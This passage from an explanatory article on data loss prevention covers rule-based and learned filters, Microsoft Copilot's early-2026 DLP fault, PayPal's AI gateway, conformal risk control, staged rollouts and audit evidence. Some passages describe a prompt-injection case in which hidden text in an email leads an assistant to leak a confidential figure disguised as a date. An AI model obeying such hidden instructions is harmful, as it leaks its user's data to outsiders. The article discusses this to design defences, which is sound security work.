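Exact rules can also block useful work. Bob is allowed to read almost nothing in Alice's mailbox apart from their own correspondence, so an assistant that follows the rule strictly can't check her calendar to suggest a date. Asking Alice for consent solves this, and she can judge a question like "Use the Project X accounts in a reply to Bob?" more easily than she can find a figure hidden in a date. But if the assistant asks twenty times a day, she will probably start agreeing without reading. The developers in Rahman and colleagues' study bypassed half of the warnings they received.

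Microsoft has also introduced a blunter rule that applies at the first step. Administrators can now stop Copilot from using external email as source material, according to *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026). Hidden text in Bob's email would then have no effect, but presumably Copilot couldn't help with a reply to him either. The setting was off by default in August 2026.

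A person with permission can still leak data. None of these rules stops Alice from telling Bob the revenue over lunch, and Ding's job gave him access to the files he took from Google. But access control reduces the number of people who could leak a given file.

Finally, the software that enforces the rule can fail or start late. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that new policies in Microsoft 365 took a long time to take effect, including ones that block sharing with named users and domains. A rule that an administrator saves on Monday may not yet protect the firm that evening.

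### The Copilot failure of early 2026

Microsoft customers can create a DLP rule that stops Copilot from using emails and documents with a chosen label. This control is deterministic because Copilot only has to check the label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails anyway. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft's 3 February advisory attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

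Microsoft confirmed the fault. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that it "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", because the user had written the emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the threads in those folders presumably also included incoming messages, but the user could already read those. Microsoft didn't disclose how many customers the fault affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

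There is good evidence that the DLP rule failed for about three weeks, but no evidence in these reports that an outsider received anything. Access control, which Bhatt and colleagues recommend, apparently kept working. The DLP rule was an extra control for customers who wanted to keep an AI system from processing certain emails, even on behalf of people allowed to read them, and those customers didn't get that protection while it was failing.

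In Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke the check. A rule that skips a folder may release every labelled item in it, whereas a classifier with a 1.6% miss rate releases a few items of most kinds. A fixed rule is also much easier to test than a classifier. Putting one labelled email in each folder and asking Copilot one question would probably have exposed the fault, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros questioned why Microsoft had not caught it that way.

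The publication found a smaller limitation when it tested Copilot after the fix. It asked about an invented "Project Bunny", and Copilot refused to disclose the labelled email but reported finding an internal reference to the project. For the Kestrel merger, confirming that such an email exists could itself be a leak.

### A gateway that combines rules with a learned detector

PayPal has built a system that uses fixed rules and a learned detector for different jobs. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, October 2026) describes this system, a gateway that connects PayPal's staff and applications to language models, most of which belong to other companies. More than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications send it millions of requests a day.

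Fixed rules determine who may use which model. Applications that use the gateway's standard interface can't easily bypass it, because the gateway holds the credentials for the outside models and the applications don't. An employee could still bypass it with a personal account on a personal phone. When someone requests a model they may not use, the gateway responds as it would for a model that doesn't exist, which avoids the kind of hint that Copilot gave about Project Bunny.

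The learned detector looks for personal and payment data in prompts, alongside pattern rules. Depending on the application, the gateway then does one of three things:

- It blocks the request.
- It masks or removes the sensitive parts.
- It replaces each sensitive value with a realistic substitute, and puts the original back when the answer returns.

The third option suits conversations, because a model can't apply an age limit to a date of birth that the gateway has masked.

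Sasidharan and colleagues decided in advance what happens when each part breaks:

| Failure | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that makes access decisions is down | Rejects the request |
| The check for sensitive data can't finish | Doesn't send the request |
| A policy update fails to load | Keeps using the last good version |
| The service that collects metrics is down | Carries on as normal |

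Failing closed means refusing a request when a check can't finish. For the applications where PayPal has turned inspection on, this makes "the gateway sends no request without inspection" close to a security guarantee. It doesn't help when a check finishes but gets the answer wrong. Sasidharan and colleagues write that DLP "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent", because detection is probabilistic and its accuracy varies by type of data.

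Keeping the last good version of a policy also has a drawback, because a permission that an administrator has just withdrawn may stay in force. The gateway partly addresses this by showing administrators which version they have saved and which one it is enforcing. This would also have helped with the delays that Redmond found.

The paper is strong evidence that a large company can run this design at scale. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, so failing closed evidently doesn't have to stop the business. But Sasidharan and colleagues give no miss rate for the detector, so the paper is weak evidence about how much sensitive data gets through. Somebody also has to decide correctly which applications need inspection. The system has about 52,000 lines of code, far more than anyone could verify completely, though the access rules are in a separate part that PayPal can test on its own. Sasidharan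 and colleagues also note that a gateway with credentials for every provider is an attractive target.

### What conformal risk control can promise

PayPal gives no numerical guarantee for its detector. A firm that wants one can use conformal risk control, a method for choosing a threshold so that the average error on new items stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee is statistical, and the method works with any classifier.

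Suppose the firm is willing to miss 2% of sensitive items. It takes 1,000 labelled sensitive items that it hasn't used for training or tuning, scores them, and finds the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is 1,000 and α is 0.02. The firm can accept at most 19 misses, because (19 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is just under 2%. It therefore sets the threshold at the 20th-lowest score and blocks everything at or above it.

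This works because the next sensitive item's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores, provided all 1,001 items come from the same source in no particular order. The classifier releases the new item only if its score is among the lowest 20, which has a probability of at most 20/1,001. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the new item being a miss.

The method also covers errors that are a matter of degree, such as the share of a document's identifiers that a redaction tool leaves visible. The firm adds up those shares instead of counting misses. The only condition is that lowering the threshold never makes the error larger.

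The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, though a bad one has to block more harmless mail to meet the limit. The guarantee also doesn't need much data. A limit of 2% takes 49 sensitive items and a limit of 0.1% takes 999, provided the threshold catches all of them.

However, the 2% is an average over all the samples the firm might have drawn. With 1,000 items, about one sample in twenty will produce a threshold with a true miss rate above roughly 2.8%. The 2% is also an average over types of data, so the classifier could still miss 15% of design documents. The firm can calibrate each type separately if it has enough examples of each.

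Distribution shift invalidates the argument about ranks, because the new item no longer comes from the same source as the others. If 10% of live sensitive items are of a kind that the sample didn't include, the classifier might miss all of them, and the overall miss rate could reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8%. The formula doesn't account for this, so the firm would have to discover the new kind of item another way, such as through the checks on live traffic.

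The 2% chance of release assumes that a document is drawn at random, and an adversary violates that assumption. The departing engineer rewrites the document until its score falls below the threshold, so its chance of release is 100%. The 2% figure is still correct for everyone else's mail.

### Filters with the same blind spots

Adding a second filter can lower the miss rate, but how much depends on whether the filters' errors are independent. If they are, and each filter misses 2% of sensitive items, two filters will both miss 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and three will all miss 0.0008%, or one item in 125,000.

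It is rarely safe to assume that filters fail independently. Suppose that 1% of sensitive items get past every filter, perhaps because they are about Kestrel and no filter has the context. Each filter misses about another 1% for unrelated reasons, so each still misses 2% in testing.

| Filters in a row | Share missed if errors are independent | Share missed with a 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
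| One | 2% | 2% |
| Two | 0.04% | 1.01% |
| Three | 0.0008% | 1.0001% |

With two filters, the firm misses 25 times the number of items calculated by multiplication, and the third filter adds almost nothing. False blocks also increase, since two filters that each block 0.46% of harmless mail could together block up to 0.92%, or about 9,200 items a day in the earlier example.

Two filters may share a blind spot because they rely on the same text extraction, so neither can read a scanned page that the extraction garbles. They may also have been trained on the same public examples, or both may read only the start of a file. An extra layer may then add nothing, as happened with each of SafeGPT's context-judging components on the personal data test.

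Two filters can also have a lower combined miss rate than the product of their separate rates, if each tends to catch what the other misses. A pattern rule for card numbers and a classifier for design documents may share hardly any misses. The only way to find out is to run both on the same test items and count the ones that get past both. If 8 of 1,000 do, the combined miss rate is about 0.8%, whatever the separate rates are.

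Against an attacker, the combined rate on ordinary mail matters much less than whether the controls share a blind spot. The email to Alice passes an input filter that misses the hidden text, an output filter that finds a harmless date, and Alice herself. Another filter that checks the reply for sensitive figures wouldn't help, because the figure isn't there in a form it could recognise.

A fixed rule adds more protection than another filter because it fails for different reasons than the classifier does. Suppose the payroll department makes 100 serious mistakes in a year, 90 involving wrong addresses and 10 involving design documents sent to the accountant. The destination allow-list stops all 90, and a classifier that misses 15% of design documents stops eight or nine of the other 10. If malware on the payroll server then tries to send the salaries to an attacker's address, the classifier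 may be useless, but the allow-list still blocks the transfer as long as its assumptions hold.

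## Running a trial, accepting the system and checking it in use

A firm that has tested its classifier and chosen its fixed rules still has to find out how they work together with its own mail, staff and reviewers. If it switched everything on at once, one bad setting could hold up thousands of emails before anyone corrected it. A staged trial limits the damage:

1. Write down what the firm will claim about the classifier, and the limits of that claim.
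2. Run the classifier in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them.
3. Enforce its decisions on a small group.
4. Set the limits that the results must meet.
5. Name the person who accepts the remaining risk.
6. Extend enforcement to everyone else in stages.

### Writing down the claim

"The classifier protects our sensitive data" is too vague for any trial to refute. A usable claim specifies the types of data, the channel, the language, the kind of sender, the threshold and the unit the firm counts. The company that sends a million items a day might write: "At its current threshold, the classifier releases at most 3% of the English-language emails in which staff accidentally send payroll records, customer records or contracts through our gateway." This claim doesn't cover an engineer who disguises a design document, because the engineer is acting deliberately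 and design documents aren't among the listed types of data.

The firm should write the claim before it has any results. Otherwise, it can quietly drop contracts from the claim if the classifier does badly on them. The firm can reasonably narrow the claim after a bad result, but it should then test the narrower claim on new emails.

### Shadow mode

Microsoft Purview, for example, calls shadow mode "simulation mode". According to Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode*, the software evaluates a policy as if it were in force and reports the results on a separate dashboard. One tab gives the number of items scanned and matched, another lists the matched items so administrators can read them, and a third lists alerts. For emails and chat messages, the simulation covers only new items, but it also scans existing files in Microsoft's cloud storage.

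Shadow mode doesn't stop any leaks. Over 15 days, 15,000 sensitive items would leave the example company if it had no other protection. A firm that already has DLP can avoid this problem by keeping its original policy on while it simulates a revised copy, as Microsoft suggests.

A shadow run measures false blocks very well without delaying anyone's email. The example classifier flags 5,579 items a day. If reviewers read a random 1,000 flagged items and find that 824 are harmless, the company can expect between about 4,460 and 4,730 false blocks a day.

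Some of Purview's settings and limits need attention:

- A simulation can run for up to 15 days, and Microsoft keeps the results for 30. (Another Microsoft page says a policy can stay in simulation for longer, with only the latest 30 days on display.) A 15-day run could easily miss the quarterly accounts.
- For files in cloud storage, the dashboard displays only the first 100 matches for review, which are not a random sample.
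- An administrator can choose to have the policy turn on automatically if nobody edits it within fifteen days of the simulation. A firm that uses this option could begin enforcement without anyone having looked at the results.

Microsoft's *Understand DLP deployment and simulation mode* says that simulation gives reliable insight because it uses the same logic as enforcement. That describes the software fairly, but staff don't see the decisions in a silent simulation, so it can't show how many people will override a block or send the file from their phones instead. The same page tells administrators to check whether the policy detects the right types of data, but the dashboard's review tabs list only items that matched, so administrators can find false alarms there but not misses.

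### Enforcing on a small group

Microsoft's *Create and Deploy data loss prevention policies* recommends keeping a policy off until stakeholders have reviewed it, then running it in simulation, then showing warnings to a pilot group while still in simulation, and then turning it on for everyone in its scope. Under this plan, the software would not block any email until the full launch. Microsoft's training page adds a period of limited enforcement followed by gradual expansion, which seems much safer.

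Purview can also block an item but let the sender override the block by giving a reason. Microsoft says these overrides help administrators identify false positives. But an override doesn't prove that the block was wrong, since many developers in Rahman and colleagues' study knowingly bypassed warnings about real secrets.

Microsoft suggests a pilot group of early adopters who can give feedback and later help their colleagues. Early adopters are good at finding problems, but they are probably more patient than most staff, so a pilot limited to them will underestimate complaints and workarounds. The firm should add whole departments to the pilot, including payroll and at least one likely to object. It can then compare their use of webmail and AI sites with that of similar departments outside the pilot.

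A small pilot can also hide a shortage of reviewers. If the pilot group sends 2% of the example company's mail, it generates about 112 alarms a day, which two reviewers can clear easily. The whole company would need about 66 reviewers working at the same speed. If the company plans to employ only ten, it should give the pilot 2% of their time, enough to review about 17 of the 112 alarms. It will then discover the backlog while only a few people are affected.

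The pilot provides very little evidence about misses, because in 20 working days the group would send about 400 sensitive items and the classifier would miss about six.

### Setting the limits and accepting the risk

The first weeks of the pilot give the firm realistic figures for delays and review time, which it can use to set its acceptance limits. It should then judge the system on results from later weeks. The example company might choose these:

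| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Sensitive test emails that the classifier releases | 95% upper bound of 3% overall and 10% for each type of data |
| Harmless emails held | 5,000 a day for the whole company |
| Delay to harmless emails | 95% released within two hours |
| Held planted documents that reviewers wrongly release | 95% upper bound of 10% |
| Sensitive test emails that exceptions let through | 1% |

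The limits on errors apply to the upper bound because a small test can produce a low rate by luck.

Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* gives this job to a senior official, who must authorise a system before it starts operating and "explicitly accept the risk". NIST describes the role for federal agencies, but a company can copy it. The head of operations would be a sensible choice if that person both pays for the reviewers and answers for leaks. Because the DLP manager is under constant pressure to reduce false blocks, they would be a poor choice. NIST also includes an option to use independent assessors, who must not assess their own work.

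If the results meet the limits, the company can extend enforcement to 10% of its mail, then half, then all of it, checking the limits at each stage. It should decide in advance what would make it go back a stage, such as three days in a row with too many held emails.

### Why misses stay hidden

An email the classifier misses raises no alert, and the recipient may never mention it. Unless someone reads released mail, the firm can run a bad classifier for years without any sign of trouble.

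Suppose reviewers at the example company read a random 3,000 of the 994,421 items released in a day and find nothing sensitive. At one minute each, this takes 50 hours. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of released items could still be sensitive, which is about 994 misses a day. The classifier correctly blocks 984 a day, so it could be catching as few as 984/(984 + 994), or about 50%, of leaks.

The classifier in the example misses 16 items and would pass this check about 95% of the time. But a classifier that missed 200 sensitive items a day would also pass more than half the time. A clean sample of 3,000 rules out a disastrous classifier, but it can't distinguish an excellent classifier from a mediocre one.

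### What lawyers have learned about sampling

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search a very large collection for relevant documents. Software ranks the documents, and people read only those above a cutoff. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* calls the unread documents the "discard pile" and the share of them that is relevant the "elusion rate". Released mail is the DLP equivalent of the discard pile, and its elusion rate in the example is 16 in 994,421, or about 0.0016%.

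Some legal software makes it easy to sample the documents a classifier rejected. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* describes how to search for untagged documents that score between zero and the threshold, then draw a sample from the results. A DLP owner whose dashboard lists only matches has to compile the non-matches from other logs.

ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document review, describes how to work backwards from a target. The reviewer calculates how many missed documents the target recall allows, converts that into a maximum elusion rate, and then finds a sample large enough to test it. In its example, a sample of 1,078 documents with no more than 7 relevant ones shows, at 95% confidence, that the elusion rate is below 1.33%. On the example company's mail, 1.33% would allow about 13,200 misses a day, so a sample that is adequate for a lawsuit could be useless for email.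 The same steps give these figures for the company:

| Share of leaks the company wants to show it catches | Misses allowed a day | Released items to read, with none sensitive | Chance that the example classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 984 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 80% | 246 | 12,100 | 82% |
| 90% | 109 | 27,300 | 64% |
| 95% | 52 | 57,600 | 40% |
| 98% | 20 | 149,000 | 9% |

The last column shows why the firm should allow for a few misses when it plans a large sample. The example classifier catches 98% of leaks, but it would usually fail a test that required a perfect score on 149,000 items.

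The company doesn't have to read all of these at once. If reviewers read 150 released items on each of 250 working days and find none sensitive, those 37,500 items support an upper limit of about 80 misses a day, or a catch rate of at least 92%. This works only if the classifier and the mail stay much the same all year.

The firm also has to decide the sample size beforehand. If it instead draws a new sample of 3,000 items each week and reports the first clean one, a classifier that misses 994 items a day has a 46% chance of passing within twelve weeks. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that most stopping rules for one common type of legal review lacked valid statistical guarantees, and derived sampling rules that have them. They also found that overshooting a recall target, which earlier evaluations had treated as harmless or even desirable, is a major source of unnecessary cost, so a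 firm that needs to show 90% recall should not automatically pay to show 98%.

Reviewers' mistakes make any sample less reliable. Relativity warns that its validation doesn't check for human error. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the sensitive items they read, the limit of 994 misses rises to about 1,240. ACEDS warns that sampling only the unread documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents people have already judged, both relevant and irrelevant. For DLP, this means checking some of the blocks reviewers confirmed and some of the held emails they released.

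### Finding more misses with the same effort

Reviewers can find more misses by reading extra items that score just below the threshold. In the bell-curve model, 11 of the 16 daily misses are among the roughly 10,000 released items in this range. If reviewers read 2,000 of these items and 1,000 of the rest each day, they will probably find about two misses a day instead of about one every three weeks. They can study those misses to see what the classifier gets wrong.

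But this plan gives a looser limit on total misses. The 1,000 items from the rest represent about 984,000, so finding no misses among them still allows about 2,950 a day, three times as many as the simple random sample allows. The firm also has to weight the results, because treating the sample as random would turn two misses in 3,000 into an estimate of about 660 a day. It is better to keep the random sample and read extra items near the threshold.

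A large language model could read far more released mail than people can and flag anything suspicious for a reviewer. The number of misses found this way is only a lower limit, because the model may overlook the same kinds of messages as the classifier.

Testers can also plant invented sensitive files by sending them through the live gateway to an outside mailbox that the firm controls, then counting how many arrive. This tests the exceptions, the text extraction and the reviewers as well as the classifier. If none of 300 planted files arrives, fewer than about 1% of similar files would get through.

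Planted files may differ from real ones, because testers tend to plant tidy files with a clear "SSN" column, which are the easiest to catch. The planted numbers also need to be valid. A classifier should let through an invented card number with a wrong checksum, so this should not count as a miss. AV-TEST (2021), a German testing laboratory, generated valid German identity numbers and put them into ordinary office documents. When the laboratory changed the file extensions, Microsoft's Office 365 detected only 40% of the files it had previously detected. When the laboratory changed the separators within the numbers, the figure was 20%. A firm should vary the format of its planted documents in similar ways, and exclude these documents from its figures for real traffic.

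Microsoft also offers a command that reports whether a file matches a policy. It is useful for checking a planted file, but it works only for items in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage services, and only with simple conditions. It doesn't test whether a mail gateway would have stopped the file.

The firm can also trace leaks it already knows about. Suppose it learns of 60 in a month from customers, recipients and its own staff. It finds from the logs that 25 used a channel the software doesn't inspect, 10 matched an exception, 5 were held until a reviewer released them, and the classifier missed 20. A perfect classifier would have stopped only those 20, a third of the total. Known leaks are a biased sample, though, because an honest accountant who receives a misdirected spreadsheet is more likely to report it than a competitor, who may keep it. They also can't be used alone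 to calculate a miss rate, because they don't include the attempted leaks that were stopped.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate the total number of misses from two separate lists. If outsiders' reports lead to 20 misses, the reviewers' sampling finds 48, and 3 are on both lists, the estimated total for the month is 20 × 48/3, or 320. This estimate is rough, since an overlap of 2 would make it 480 and an overlap of 4 would make it 240. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a miss more likely to be on the other. Obvious leaks are probably more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low.

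### What outside assessments cover

A certificate or an audit report may show that a firm has a DLP system without showing how well it works. ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security, and its 2022 edition added control 8.12 on data leakage. The control's text, reproduced in AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.8.12* and Cloudaware's *8.12 Data leakage prevention*, requires organisations to apply "data leakage prevention measures" to systems, networks and devices that handle sensitive information, but it sets no maximum error rate. Advisera, a consultancy, says a firm can document the control with a classification policy, procedures for the IT department and an IT security policy. A firm could have all of these documents even if its classifier missed half of its leaks.

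NIST's catalogue requires more. Under control SC-7(10), organisations must prevent both deliberate and accidental exfiltration and run exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose. The control lists DLP tools as one technique among many. Control AC-4 requires organisations to enforce approved rules about where information may flow, with optional additions for content filters, human review and the handling of data after a filter fails. Neither control sets a pass mark for a classifier, and NIST changed neither when it updated the catalogue in August 2025.

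NIST's general rule for assessments is more useful here. Assessors determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A DLP system can meet the first condition and fail the last, so it helps to ask what each piece of evidence supports:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A written policy and a software licence | The firm intends to use DLP |
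| A record of the current settings | The policy was on for certain users that day |
| A planted payroll file that the gateway blocked | The system stops that file on that route |
| A labelled test with a confidence bound | The average miss rate for similar emails |
| A random sample of released mail | An upper limit on misses in live traffic |

Many compliance checks stop at the second row. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* links 18 of its policies to NIST's exfiltration control, including one about disk encryption in Amazon's cloud. Disk encryption is worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop the payroll clerk from choosing the wrong address. STIG Viewer's *Prevent Unauthorized Exfiltration* says that the Secure Controls Framework, another catalogue, requires that automated mechanisms "exist" to prevent exfiltration.

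The British Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security for defence suppliers (Def Stan 05-138, Issue 4)* (2024) includes a control, reproduced by myctrl.tools, that requires suppliers to conduct exfiltration tests on both authorised and covert channels at least every 12 months. The standard covers all of the ministry's procurements but sets different controls for four levels of risk. Passing such a test gives a supplier better evidence than a policy document, though its value depends on how hard the testers tried.

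Independent product tests are scarce and narrower than a buyer might expect. In the AV-TEST comparison, Kaspersky's product detected all seven types of German personal data it was scored on, with no false positives. Office 365 found just under 25% of the sensitive data, in three of the seven types. Kaspersky commissioned the test, which covered only two products and is now five years old. It is good evidence that products can differ greatly on a given kind of data, but a poor guide to which one to buy today.

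Hafa, in *DLP Review*, tested six products and updated the results in February 2026. The main table counts features but doesn't give miss or false-block rates. Teramind's product has 14 of the 17 features, yet Hafa found that it couldn't distinguish confidential data from other data. The site also places paying customers at the top of some lists. In June 2026, NSS Labs (2026) gave Zscaler's cloud security service a score of 98.85% for "security effectiveness", but that test measured protection against incoming threats, so the score doesn't mean that the service catches 98.85% of leaks.

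### When to test again

An acceptance decision applies to one version of the system, with one set of settings, on one kind of traffic. Quebec's version of the NIST control, Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026), calls for exfiltration tests every year or after any significant change. A firm should decide which changes count as significant before they happen:

| Event | What to repeat |
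|---|---|
| A new model version | The labelled test, with a list of items that only the new version releases |
| A new channel, such as chatbot prompts | A shadow run and a labelled test on text from that channel |
| A new business unit or language | A labelled test on its own messages |
| A new threshold | The error counts and the estimate of reviewers' workload |
| A rise in exceptions | The test emails, sent through the live system |

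The last of these needs a numerical limit, because exceptions accumulate gradually and no single one looks significant. The example company's limit is 1% of sensitive test emails. If exceptions reached 5%, the total share that gets out would rise from 1.6% to about 6.5% with no change to the classifier.

A vendor may also update a cloud service without telling its customers. The firm can detect this by sending the same planted documents every week and investigating any changed verdict. The firm shouldn't use these documents to estimate the miss rate, since its staff will have adjusted the system to catch them.

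### A sample acceptance statement

Here is a statement that the example company could sign after a successful trial, with invented results. It covers accidental leaks only.

> We accept version 4.2 of the classifier, at a threshold of 0.70, as a control against accidental leaks of payroll records, customer records and contracts in English-language email that passes through the company gateway. We tested it on 1,000 sensitive emails that staff sent after the training period, and it released 16. With 95% confidence, it releases at most 2.5% of sensitive emails drawn in the same way. The corresponding upper limits are 1.5% for payroll and customer records (5 released of 700) and about 6% for contracts (11 of 300). These are average rates, and the classifier may release any particular email. Reviewers wrongly released 6 of the 120 planted documents that the gateway held. If they make errors at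 the same rate on real mail, about 6.5% of sensitive emails will get out in total. Reviewers also read 3,000 randomly chosen emails that the classifier had released and found nothing sensitive. That result alone is consistent with up to 994 misses a day, or about half of all sensitive emails, so live traffic has not confirmed the test result. We will continue to sample 150 released emails each working day. The gateway holds about 4,600 harmless emails a day, and we have funded 66 reviewers to check all held emails. We make no claim about people or software trying to get data out, or about design documents, other languages, webmail, AI tools or personal devices. Separate rules hold any email that the software can't read in full and restrict where the payroll server can send data. The head of operations accepts the remaining risk for twelve months. This acceptance ends early if we change the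 model, threshold, channels or business units covered, or if exceptions let through more than 1% of our sensitive test emails.
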